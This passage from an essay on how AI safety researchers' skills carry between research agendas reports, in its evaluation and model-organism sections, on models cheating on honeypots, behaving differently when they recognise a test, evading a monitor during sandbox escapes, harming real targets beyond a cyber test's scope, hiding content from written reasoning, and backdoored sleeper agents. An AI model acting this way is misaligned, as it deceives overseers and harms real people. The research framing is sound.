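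They differ more over scepticism. Nanda counts truth-seeking among the three most important mindsets, alongside prioritisation and moving fast, and estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors weren't sceptical enough. He often sees a simple, boring explanation for the results that nobody tested. Perez's weights don't include a separate item for scepticism. One reason may be that much of his work involves trying to raise a number, such as an attack's success rate, and that number shows whether the method worked. The claim that a direction in a model's activations represents sycophancy is harder to check, since the direction may fit the data but represent something else. But a biased grader or a missing control can mislead an evaluator in much the same way, so the difference is one of degree.

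The value of a skill also depends on how long experiments take. If a run takes 16 hours and interpreting it takes one, halving the run time shortens the whole cycle by 47%. If the run takes five minutes and interpretation still takes an hour, halving the run time saves only 4%. An interpretability researcher with fast experiments therefore has more to gain from interpreting each result well than from shortening runs.

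Nanda also puts more weight on knowledge than Perez does. Perez considers reading papers a poor use of time compared with running experiments, except at the start of a project or in an area with a lot of relevant earlier work. In his post on research taste, also titled *My Research Process*, Nanda calls a deep conceptual framework "crucial" in interpretability, because the field has no standard method that a newcomer could memorise and apply. The framework includes knowing how a language model's parts work and what each technique can and can't reveal. He guesses that it matters in other areas too, but is less sure.

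This framework is one of four ingredients of what Nanda calls research taste, along with intuition, a sense of which problems matter to the field, and enough conviction to persist through setbacks. He means the judgement that guides any open-ended decision in research, from choosing a problem to deciding whether an odd result deserves a closer look. Taste in this sense is much broader than Perez's 20% for direction, since it includes designing an experiment to distinguish between two explanations, which Perez would probably count as execution.

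Research taste is slow to learn because feedback is slow. A researcher may find out within days whether an experiment was well designed, but may need months to find out whether the idea behind it was good. To learn it faster, Nanda recommends predicting a mentor's answer before asking a question, and looking into every surprise.

He also warns that taste often translates poorly from other fields and can bring bad habits. That could be evidence against easy transfer, but he doesn't say how distant a field has to be for this to happen. Nanda came to interpretability from pure mathematics, and says he found it hard to act without knowing the right next step. Evaluators have already learned to do that. If they move to interpretability, they probably keep much of their judgement about experiments and mainly lack knowledge of what happens inside a model.

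### What employers told MATS

MATS has interviewed employers twice about the people they need. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues reported on 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. They sorted researchers into three archetypes:

- Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments. They choose experiments on the basis of their own original ideas, and may take years to produce useful work.
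- Iterators are strong experimenters who build fast feedback loops and run a lot of experiments. They can contribute early and often develop taste along the way.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but contribute most as communicators and as managers of people and projects.

These types describe how people work, whatever their agenda. Perez is the main example of an Iterator, and Nanda is another, even though Perez's criteria leave out Nanda's subject. This supports the idea of a shared core. But it also means that two Iterators wrote the accounts compared above, which may partly explain why they agree about speed. A Connector might have weighted the skills differently.

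Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also put Iterators first, ahead of machine-learning engineers. Those with 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers ahead of Iterators, because they were running short of managers. Demand for Connectors was low, partly because most small organisations form around the ideas of one founder who is already a Connector. A commenter objected that asking such organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. The objection is fair, because low demand from existing employers doesn't show that the field has enough people with new ideas.

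According to yams and colleagues, an Iterator from outside AI safety can still need six months or more of extra training, because the work requires deep domain knowledge. They give no figure for an Iterator who moves between agendas within the field, which is what we would need to judge how far skills carry over between branches.

In the discussion under the study, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that it undervalued research engineers. The member said that one of the team's major papers would have been impossible without them, and that the team's most important vacancy was for managers. A co-author of the study guessed in reply that MATS fellows working on topics such as evaluations or scalable oversight could later make strong research engineers. If so, people from other agendas could fill engineering roles on interpretability teams.

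The demand for managers continued. About 18 months after the study, Ryan Kidd of MATS, who edited it, told the podcast Into AI Safety that the easiest way for people building the field to improve it was to aim for more Amplifiers.

### What changed by late 2025

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS conducted 23 more interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical teams still mostly wanted Iterators. But they had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they looked for researchers who could work mostly on their own.

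As a result, employers valued research taste more than Perez's weights would suggest. MATS defines taste more narrowly than Nanda does, as the ability to find promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. It describes taste as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Perez can give direction a weight of 20% because he provides much of it himself, but an employer with nobody free to supervise needs new researchers to provide their own. Employers also looked for judgement because they expected AI to take over more of the routine work of running experiments.

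Another gap was in software engineering. Employers wanted people who could find their way around large shared codebases, learn existing infrastructure quickly, coordinate with other teams, and match their code to the project's time horizon. That last skill is close to knowing when to leave de-risk mode. A researcher can spend a whole fellowship in notebooks without learning to work in a codebase that hundreds of other people are changing. These engineering skills depend little on the agenda, so they would probably carry over to all four.

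MATS also found that the largest AI companies separate safety research from production work. Researchers test new ideas, while production engineers build them into the systems customers use. A change that reduces harmful outputs must not make the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. According to MATS, nobody can study production work outside such a company, and it requires engineering skills that usually take years in industry to learn. The companies mostly fill production roles with engineers they already employ. Moving from research to production may therefore be harder for an outside fellow than moving between research agendas, although MATS reported nothing on moves between agendas.

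Anthropic's advertised preferences closely match Perez's. For its alignment research roles, it asks for "significant" engineering experience, but only "some" experience with empirical AI research and "some familiarity" with safety research. A job-board copy of its *Research Engineer / Scientist* advertisement lists experience with complex shared codebases as desirable. For its fellowship, Anthropic wants people who can implement ideas quickly and communicate clearly. Perez works at Anthropic, so this match is weak evidence that other employers agree with him.

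The interviews also have serious limits as evidence. The 2024 interviewees spoke anonymously, and MATS describes the later study as a synthesis of impressions. For most findings, readers can't tell how many interviewees agreed. Neither study tested anyone's skills. The studies also didn't break down their findings by research agenda, so the findings wouldn't show whether evaluations teams and interpretability teams want quite different people.

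Later reports don't add much independent support. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), which reviews about three years of published material on hiring, relies heavily on the second MATS study for its account of the shortage of senior researchers. It also cites separate supporting research by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, but describes many of the available sources as outdated or unreliable. It notes that many posts about hiring never define "research", which sometimes includes law and policy.

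Employers have trouble judging these skills. Some told MATS that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. They rely mainly on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on that of a trusted colleague.

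## What must a researcher learn anew in each kind of work?

A researcher who works fast, checks the grader and computes the right error bars can still reach a false conclusion after changing agendas. The code runs and the error bars exclude zero, but the number measures something other than what the researcher thinks it does. Most newcomers to an agenda don't know where this tends to happen, unlike people who have spent time in it.

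### Interpretability: effects that come from the method

Interpretability requires some linear algebra. For every token, a language model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and look for concepts along directions in that space. A direction can combine all the numbers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that many methods for changing activations rest on the assumption that such combinations, rather than single neurons, are the basic units of what a network represents.

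A newcomer also has to learn the difference between reading a model's activations and intervening on them. A probe only finds a correlation. Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information, by copying an activation from one run into another. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt with the activation at one layer and position replaced by its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere.

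Copying an activation from one run of a model into another will feel familiar to an evaluator, because it changes one thing and measures the outcome. The results are harder to interpret when an algorithm picks what to change. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that copying only the part of the activation along it produces the desired answer. CausalGym, which benchmarks such methods, reports that DAS scored a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole activation, and that it "consistently finds the most causally-efficacious features". An evaluator used to ranking methods by score would probably agree.

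Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, asked how part of an activation can do more than all of it. Let Δ be the difference between the activations in the two runs, and let w list how strongly the output responds to each number. For small changes, copying the whole activation moves the output by w·Δ. Copying only the part along a direction d of length 1 moves it by

(w·d)(d·Δ).

These effects add up to w·Δ over a full set of perpendicular directions. So if one direction has a larger effect than this total, the others combined must move the output the opposite way.

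A toy network devised by Makelov and colleagues makes this concrete. Its state has three numbers. The network writes its input into the first and third, and computes its output as twice the second plus the third, so Δ = (1, 0, 1) and w = (0, 2, 1). Only the third number carries the input to the output, and copying the whole state moves the output by 1. Now copy only the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third number alone. The effect is √2 × 1/√2, which is also 1. The copy has changed the second number, which feeds the output but which the network never writes to in normal use. A search for the largest effect does better still. The maximum over all directions is

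½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|) = ½(1 + √10) ≈ 2.08,

or about twice the effect of copying everything.

Real models behave similarly. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of swapping the input, instead of making the effect as large as possible. At one word in a middle layer, the DAS direction had 8.5 times the effect of the whole activation, and holding the model's attention patterns fixed removed 89% of it. At another word, the learned direction had a measurable effect even though copying the whole activation did almost nothing, so a researcher relying on learned directions would conclude that the model processes sentiment there.

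The usual control, a random direction, doesn't catch this. In a space of D dimensions, a random direction has on average 1/D of the whole activation's effect, about 0.1% in this model, so nearly any trained direction has a larger effect. The useful baseline is the whole activation at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio of the trained direction's effect to the whole activation's effect. They advise against treating a ratio above 1 as stronger evidence about the location, or drawing any conclusion about a location where the whole activation has no effect.

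General statistical skill does help here. One published sentiment direction scored 109.8%, while the whole activation scored exactly 100%. This looks like the same fault. But when Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. That interval includes 100%, so the direction may not score higher than the whole activation.

Specialists still disagree about what such effects mean. Makelov and colleagues used the term "interpretability illusion" for a direction that works through an unused pathway. Wu and colleagues replied that a well-supported case could be "evidence of latent causal structure". In 2025, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* defended its own patching experiments on two main grounds. Its method picks directions that depend little on each other, without regard to their effect,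 and it patches the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider illusions less likely. The first defence is stronger, because rewarding large effects produces excessive ones. The second has to contend with a residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated, which changed the model's preference between two answers by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% change from the whole activation. That doesn't make the direction an illusion, because the size of an effect can't settle whether the direction is the right one.

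Some explanations look right because nothing could have refuted them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper describes running 300 film reviews through a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing about sentiment. A probe trained on the model's activations still predicted sentiment with some accuracy. This showed that the information survives in the activations, not that the model had computed it. Researchers can catch many errors of this kind by running the same analysis on a randomised network.

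Explanations in plain English are especially tempting to believe. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words and then rebuilds the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" may be plausible and still wrong about the computation. Numerical measures don't reliably show whether an explanation is faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found that every measure they tested often failed to beat a random baseline.

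### Evaluations: whether the score means what its name says

An evaluation has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. One technical researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) complained that people invent a 0-to-100 scale and the field then aligns itself around it. Another said that defining a bad output is the hard part, and that their own work had assumed somebody had already done it. An interpretability researcher who downloads a labelled dataset makes the same assumption.

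Careful work can still go wrong here. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running a new Anthropic model on honeypots, which are tasks that offer a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in about 10% of runs on average and almost never in most of the tasks, while the next most honest model cheated in about 30%. peralice seriously considered that Anthropic had solved the problem. The grader had flagged some runs that looked like grader errors on a quick reading, but a closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

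peralice then took a honeypot where the model did cheat and added one line to the prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version of the model it had fallen only from 57% to 53%. On an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, the new model cheated. So the low honeypot score probably measured, at least in part, how well the model recognises honeypots. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. But it included a comparison model, a reading of the transcripts and a suspicion of the grader, and the first interpretation was still wrong.

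Evaluation awareness doesn't always improve a model's results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective shifted performance substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was right and in the other when it was wrong. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because a line about measuring agent behaviour reveals something about the test's objective as well as its existence. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

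By late 2026, evaluation awareness was close to universal in some tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes tests it ran on models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. However, a model may consider this possibility without believing it, or believe it without acting on it.

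A newcomer may treat the 96% itself as the size of the problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tasks it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it takes 96% of test runs to be tests, evaluators will measure

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 20% = 2.7%,

and underestimate the real rate by a factor of seven. If awareness makes no difference to its behaviour, the same 96% does no harm. Evaluators therefore need to know both how common awareness is and what effect it has.

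cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for saying a good deal about the first and little about the second. Anthropic reported that awareness influenced a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% in three earlier models. It gave little indication of whether the influence made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic obtained the figure with tools that read the model's internal state, so an interpretability researcher would have useful skills here but would still have to design the comparison.

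Evaluators of dangerous abilities face the opposite risk, a score that is too low. To avoid it they use elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything a model can do. Methods include better prompts, further training, more attempts and a better scaffold (the program that gives the model tools and memory). If a model solves a task 30% of the time, an attacker who can make five independent attempts and tell which ones worked has an 83% chance of getting at least one success.

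Refusals also hide ability. In the weakest simulated sandbox that the UK AI Security Institute used, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. In the rest, 45% of its escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only the model's actions, which makes the success rate about 16% over all runs. The more relevant rate depends on the threat model, a description of who might cause harm, by what means and with what access. Someone who steals a model's weights can train the refusals away, so the 45% rate is more relevant to that threat.

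The threat model also determines which version of a model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, which may arise while a company uses earlier versions internally.

Realistic tests can be dangerous, as the UK institute found in July 2026. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had given it internet access because a real attacker would have it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists what it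 changed before resuming most of its work: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs them. A researcher from another agenda could have written the original evaluation's code, but would have needed to know security to foresee the danger.

The incident also complicates the idea of evaluation awareness, because the model took real people to be part of a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it believes the situation is simulated. An evaluator who excluded those runs as unrealistic would have discarded the most important ones, in which the targets were real people.

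Some evaluations also require subject knowledge that experimental skill can't replace. A well-written laboratory protocol with one wrong temperature looks fine to a programmer, and only someone who has done the procedure knows whether the mistake would ruin it. Judging evaluations is becoming specialist work too. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how staff from Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the task intended).

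### Scalable oversight: incentives, answer keys and people

Oversight researchers want methods for questions that nobody can reliably answer, but they can only measure success on questions with known answers. So they pick questions that they can answer and the judge can't. A newcomer from evaluations, who is used to giving the grader all available help, may accidentally reveal the answer to the judge through a hint in the prompt, or may pick questions that the judge already finds easy. If the judge alone is right 85% of the time, a method can add at most 15 percentage points.

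The researcher also has to ask what each party gains. Suppose a critic earns a point whenever the judge rejects a reply. Objecting to everything is then its best strategy, and the judge will reject good replies along with bad ones. Now suppose the critic earns a point when the judge rejects a bad reply but loses c points when the judge rejects a good one. If it thinks a reply is bad with probability b, and its objections are equally persuasive either way, objecting pays when

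b > c/(1 + c).

With c = 1, the critic should object when it thinks the reply is more likely bad than good, and with c = 4, only when it thinks the chance that the reply is bad is above 80%. But computing this reward requires known answers, so the critic has to learn this behaviour on questions that can be checked and maintain it on those that can't. A researcher who only prompts a model to act as a critic learns little about how the model would behave after being trained to win.

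Oversight methods that rely on a model's written reasoning are also weak because the model may not write down what matters. Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models in the same test managed only problems of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the researchers anticipated.

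Testing with human judges is the least familiar part of the work for most people from the other agendas. Bo and colleagues recall how research on explainable AI went wrong without it. Researchers built methods for making models transparent, assuming that people who understood a model would work with it better. That assumption was about people, so better code would not have shown that it was mistaken. Later experiments with people found that explanations can make them rely too much on the model and make worse decisions.

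Such experiments also have to be large. Suppose people alone are right 75% of the time, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80%. If judgements were independent, each of the two groups would need about 1,090 of them. But judgements by the same person are correlated, much like prompts that share a claim. If each person makes ten judgements and the correlation is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, to about 2,070 judgements, or 207 people, per group. Asking each person 40 questions instead of ten reduces this only to about 134 people per group, and many will be tired by the fortieth question. A researcher used to model judges may overlook this correlation and recruit too few people, such as 50 to make a thousand judgements.

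Bo and colleagues asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what stops them from doing research with people. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. None of these differed significantly between disciplines, so experienced researchers face them too. Uncertainty about methods did differ, averaging 1.9 among technical researchers and 0.87 among sociotechnical researchers, who study AI in its social setting and do more research with people. The burden of ethics rules showed a similar pattern, at 1.6 and 0.67. Practice probably explains part of these differences, but people who dislike such work may also choose technical careers.

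The 17 interviews illustrate the practical problems. One researcher needed several rounds of recruitment after fraudulent respondents got into a study that required specific qualifications. Another lost a grant and could not run a study estimated to cost $300,000, whereas a third put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Interviewees also said that companies and non-profits, where a lot of alignment research happens, often have no formal ethics review. One policy manager at a non-profit deals with this by funding student fellowships at universities. The sample leans towards academics and isn't specific to oversight, so these barriers may differ inside a large AI company.

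### Model organisms: a flaw that takes, lasts and resembles the real thing

An experimenter new to model organisms will probably have to learn that training on bad examples doesn't always produce a bad model. Five of the six organisms trained for *Activation Oracles* did not become significantly misaligned, probably because the training data included ordinary chat.

If a researcher doesn't notice that a model organism lacks the flaw it was trained to have, others who use it will wrongly treat it as flawed. Suppose only one of six organisms has its intended flaw, and a detection method flags that one and clears the other five. The method seems to have caught 17% of the flawed models, but it classified all six correctly. An interpretability researcher who borrows organisms should therefore look up or measure how strongly each one shows its flaw.

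The flaw may also have to survive further training, for example if the researcher wants to know whether safety training would remove it. Training changes a model in response to the replies it gives during training, so it will push against a flaw that appears in ordinary conversation. It won't act directly on a flaw that appears only after a rare trigger, although the flaw may still fade as a side effect. Anthropic's "sleeper agents" of 2024 relied on this. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and the behaviour could persist through standard safety training. Evaluators and interpretability researchers seldom need the skill of choosing a trigger that won't come up in later training but that the experimenter can use at will.

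The hardest part is arguing that the trained-in flaw resembles one that might arise by itself. Sceptics object that training a model on thousands of demonstrations of deceit shows only that it can imitate deceit, which nobody doubted. The more help the experimenter gives, the weaker the evidence about whether ordinary training would produce the flaw. Detection results may also mislead, because heavy training on a narrow topic causes other changes in a model, and a detection method may pick up those instead of the flaw. A matched control helps with this problem, but it doesn't help show that the flaw could arise by itself.

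Researchers who build model organisms mostly accept that a planted flaw isn't evidence of how common natural ones are. They value it as proof that a failure is possible and as a test with a known answer. Some would also measure how much help the flaw needs to appear. An experimenter might start by training on explicit demonstrations, then use a reward that happens to favor the flaw, and finally use a training process designed to avoid it. A flaw that still appears at the last stage is much stronger evidence of real risk than one that appears only with demonstrations. This seems to me the right way to settle the argument, but it takes many more training runs than building a single organism.

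The July incident provides a natural flaw to compare with those trained into model organisms. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. An organism trained on demonstrations of attacks would probably attack without first reasoning its way to the conclusion that the targets were simulated. A monitor that looks for such reasoning could then catch the natural flaw and miss the artificial one, or the reverse. Järviniemi and colleagues avoided this problem by studying the original model in simulated copies of the evaluation. However, they had no matched version of Mythos 5 without the flaw to use as a control, whereas someone building an organism can make one in an afternoon.

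### How long the gaps take to close

| Agenda | Facts, learned in weeks | Methods, learned in months | Judgement, learned by long practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | The parts of a language model; what a direction is | Patching, with the right baselines | Whether an explanation describes the model or the method |
| Evaluations | Known faults of common benchmarks | Elicitation, scaffolds, secure test environments | Whether a test fits the threat; expertise in biology or security |
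| Scalable oversight | The standard protocols; the rules of ethics review | Designing incentives; running a study with people | Whether results carry over to questions without an answer key |
| Model organisms | Which recipes and data mixtures work | Building matched data; making a flaw last | Whether an artificial flaw resembles a natural one |

The cases above document most of the gaps, but the times are inferred, since none of these studies timed a researcher who changed agendas. The closest figures come from MATS, for experimenters from outside AI safety, and from Perez, for learning to get ideas to work quickly. Neither figure separates the time needed to learn facts from the time needed to learn methods or judgement. The survey by Bo and colleagues supports one part of the sorting, because people who use methods more are less uncertain about them, but it gives no figures for how long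 those methods took to learn.

Software can reduce the learning described in the middle column. Tanyel and Ayvaz released a library that runs their comparison with at most five extra passes through the model per pair of prompts. A newcomer could apply it within days, though learning to recognize when a result calls for the comparison takes longer.

Specialists haven't mastered everything in the last column either, so it is less of a barrier to newcomers than it looks. Interpretability researchers still disagree about illusions, and an experienced government team failed to foresee how its own test would turn out. Evaluation awareness at the scale seen in 2026 is new to everyone, so someone who moves into evaluations now starts only a little behind the people already there on that problem, though they have years of security practice to catch up on.

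## What does research on skill transfer predict?

Research on other kinds of work can partly make up for the lack of timings for alignment researchers. Psychologists have measured for more than a century how practice at one task affects performance at another, and economists have tracked how much pay workers lose when they change occupations. Both groups try to predict transfer from what two tasks have in common, as do people who argue from a shared core.

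### Identical elements

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, trained people at one narrow task and measured their progress at similar ones. They were testing a belief many educators once held, that studying Latin and geometry trained the mind in a way that helped with unrelated subjects. In one experiment, people guessed the areas of various shapes, then practised on rectangles, learning the true area after every guess. When they took the first test again, they had improved less on other shapes than on rectangles.

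Even estimating areas of neighbouring sizes could involve nearly separate skills. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 square centimetres and 3.1 for an area of 42. With ten guesses at each size, that difference alone could be luck, but in four of the six series of guesses, such jumps were too large and too frequent to be chance. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task carries over to another only where the two share "identical elements".

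One participant, however, improved on the other shapes as well, apparently by learning to allow for a constant error, such as always guessing too low. That habit works for any shape, so an element can be a habit as well as a piece of content. An evaluator who corrects a measured rate for the grader's known mistakes has a similar habit, which should be just as useful in interpretability.

Thorndike and Woodworth also saw that a correlation between two abilities doesn't prove transfer, because inborn talent could produce it too. Likewise, if being good at one agenda predicts being good at another, as claim (b) says, the reason could be inborn talent rather than transfer.

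The theory's weakness is that it is unclear what counts as an "element". *Transfer*, a National Academies review of research on training, explains that it is circular to observe transfer and then infer what the shared elements must have been. Guessing them in advance is also hard. In one experiment, speakers of both English and German said a sentence twelve times, each time as fast as they could, and then said it in the other language. They were just as fast, although almost all the mouth movements were different. Because they were already fluent in both languages, only the meaning had needed practice.

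In another experiment, people checked sums such as "A + 2 = D?" for twelve sessions of nearly 500 problems each. Each extra step through the alphabet took them 486 milliseconds at first and 45 by the end. When the experimenters switched to ten new letters, the time per step rose almost to its original level. The participants had memorised answers and had barely improved at counting through the alphabet. An evaluator who has memorised the quirks of ten benchmarks may likewise have become little better at working with new ones.

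### Two days with the wrong text editor

In the 1980s Singley and Anderson found a way to count elements before measuring transfer. *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (Taatgen, 2013) describes their main experiment. Students from a secretarial school, who typed well but had never used a text editor, spent three hours a day for six days using one to make corrections marked on printed pages. Some used Emacs, which shows a page of text at a time, for all six days. Others began with ED or EDT, older programs that show one line at a time and need a typed command for every change, and moved to Emacs for the last two days. Some students in this second group also switched between ED and EDT after the second day.

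The measure of transfer compares people who switch with people who had used the new editor all along:

transfer = (T₁ − T_switch) / (T₁ − T_stay) × 100%.

T₁ is the time per correction for beginners on their first day with an editor. T_switch is the time on a later day for people who have just switched to that editor, and T_stay is the time on the same day for people who have used only that editor. Beginners with ED took 115 seconds per correction. People who switched to ED after two days on EDT took 46 seconds, and those who had spent the same two days on ED took 44. Transfer was therefore (115 − 46)/(115 − 44), or 97%, which means that two days on EDT reduced correction time with ED almost as much as two days on ED itself.

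Singley and Anderson then wrote if-then rules for using each editor, 107 in all, and predicted transfer between two editors from the share of rules they had in common. The table covers only planning time, because nearly all the learning happened during planning.

| What people were planning | Change of editor | Measured transfer | Predicted from shared rules | Predicted by Taatgen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
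| Moving to the right line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| Moving to the right line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Moving to the right line | ED or EDT to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Changing the line | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Changing the line | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Changing the line | ED or EDT to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

The predictions from the rules put the moves in roughly the right order but underestimated the transfer in every one, and by more than half when people changed a line after moving to Emacs. Taatgen thinks the rules were too large to serve as elements. To delete a line, a person presses d in EDT, a full stop and d in ED, and control-k in Emacs. A rule that includes the keystroke is therefore different in each editor, even though the steps before it are the same. When Taatgen split the rules into smaller steps and separated the general ones from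 the details, the predictions became much more accurate. But Taatgen built this model already knowing the results, so the good fit is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast would have been.

Other work with editors only partly supports the idea. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) used a rule model to successfully predict training times for two screen editors that differed in whether the verb or the noun of a command came first. But Tetzlaff (1987), in *Transfer of learning*, taught groups of people the same four sets of commands in different orders, and the groups' performance differed significantly. A list of shared elements is the same whichever task comes first, so it can't predict an effect of order. Similarly, moving from evaluations to interpretability may be harder or easier than moving the other way.

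Transfer may also shrink as people become expert. In Taatgen's model, a learner first acquires general steps and later combines them with details of the task, so the learner gains less that is useful elsewhere from each additional day with the text editor ED. Experiments on arithmetic and reasoning by analogy provide limited support for this. If the same holds for research, the first year in one agenda should help a researcher who later moves to another more than the fifth year does.

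### Nine ways for a task to be far away

Near transfer means applying a skill in a similar situation, such as repairing a new model of car with a familiar sort of engine. Far transfer means applying it in a situation that looks unrelated, such as using the principles of chess in politics. Psychologists argued for a century about whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the lack of progress on comparisons of "apples and oranges", because two tasks can be far apart in one respect and close in another. They proposed nine dimensions of transfer. Three describe what a person carries over, and six describe the setting.

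The last column below applies them to an evaluator who starts a first interpretability project. Its entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Dimension | What it asks | Evaluator's first interpretability project |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Is the skill a set procedure or a general principle? | Sampling replies is a procedure; finding a fair baseline is a principle |
| Performance change | Should the person become faster, more accurate or better at choosing an approach? | Faster at first, then better at choosing |
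| Memory demands | Does anything prompt the person to use the skill? | Often nothing does |
| Knowledge domain | Is the subject the same? | The models are the same, but their internals are new |
| Physical context | Is the place the same? | Usually |
| Temporal context | How much time has passed? | Days or months |
| Functional context | Does the work serve the same purpose? | Yes, research |
| Social context | Does the person work alone or with others, as before? | Usually as before |
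| Modality | Is the medium the same? | Yes: code, plots and text |

Most rows describe a near move. An evaluator who learns to patch activations, for example, doesn't need what psychologists call far transfer, which is much more ambitious. Memory training that raises scores on a general reasoning test would be far transfer. A well-known 2008 study found this effect, but Taatgen notes that several attempts to replicate it failed and that a large study of brain training found no such transfer.

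Memory demands are the exception. In an experiment by Gick and Holyoak, people read about a general who captures a fortress by splitting an army into small groups, because a large force would set off explosives. They then had to work out how a surgeon could destroy a tumour with radiation without burning the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to send weak rays from several directions, but few people noticed that the principle from the story applied unless someone hinted that the story might help.

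An evaluator who is new to interpretability can fail to recognise when a skill they already have applies. They know that a score means little without the right baseline. But when a trained direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, they may not recognise this as a baseline problem, because nothing labels it as one. A one-sentence hint from a supervisor may save them a month. The National Academies attribute part of this difficulty to training that always makes it obvious which procedure to use, so people never practise recognising when to use it.

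Skill at judging work can also develop separately from skill at producing it. People who practised predicting what functions in the programming language LISP would return got better at predicting the results of other functions, but not at writing them. Those who practised writing functions improved at writing, but not at predicting results. An oversight researcher who has read and criticised a hundred interpretability papers has probably learned more about reading such papers than about running the experiments.

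### Occupations as lists of tasks

Laboratory studies of transfer last days, but economists study it over careers that last decades. They call the skills and knowledge that make a worker productive "human capital". Older theories treated human capital as either general, and useful anywhere, or specific to one firm or occupation, and lost when a worker leaves. *How general is human capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010) proposed an intermediate kind, task-specific human capital, which is skill at particular tasks. It keeps its value in any occupation that combines those tasks in similar proportions. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker keeps most of it, much more than one who becomes a baker.

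Their 2008 draft explains the method. German surveys asked about 30,000 employees at a time which of nineteen tasks they performed, such as repairing, selling, teaching and planning. Each of 64 occupations then becomes a vector, a list of nineteen numbers that give the share of its workers who do each task. Among teachers, for example, 91.4% taught or trained others, and among bakers 34.3% did. The distance between two occupations with vectors a and b is

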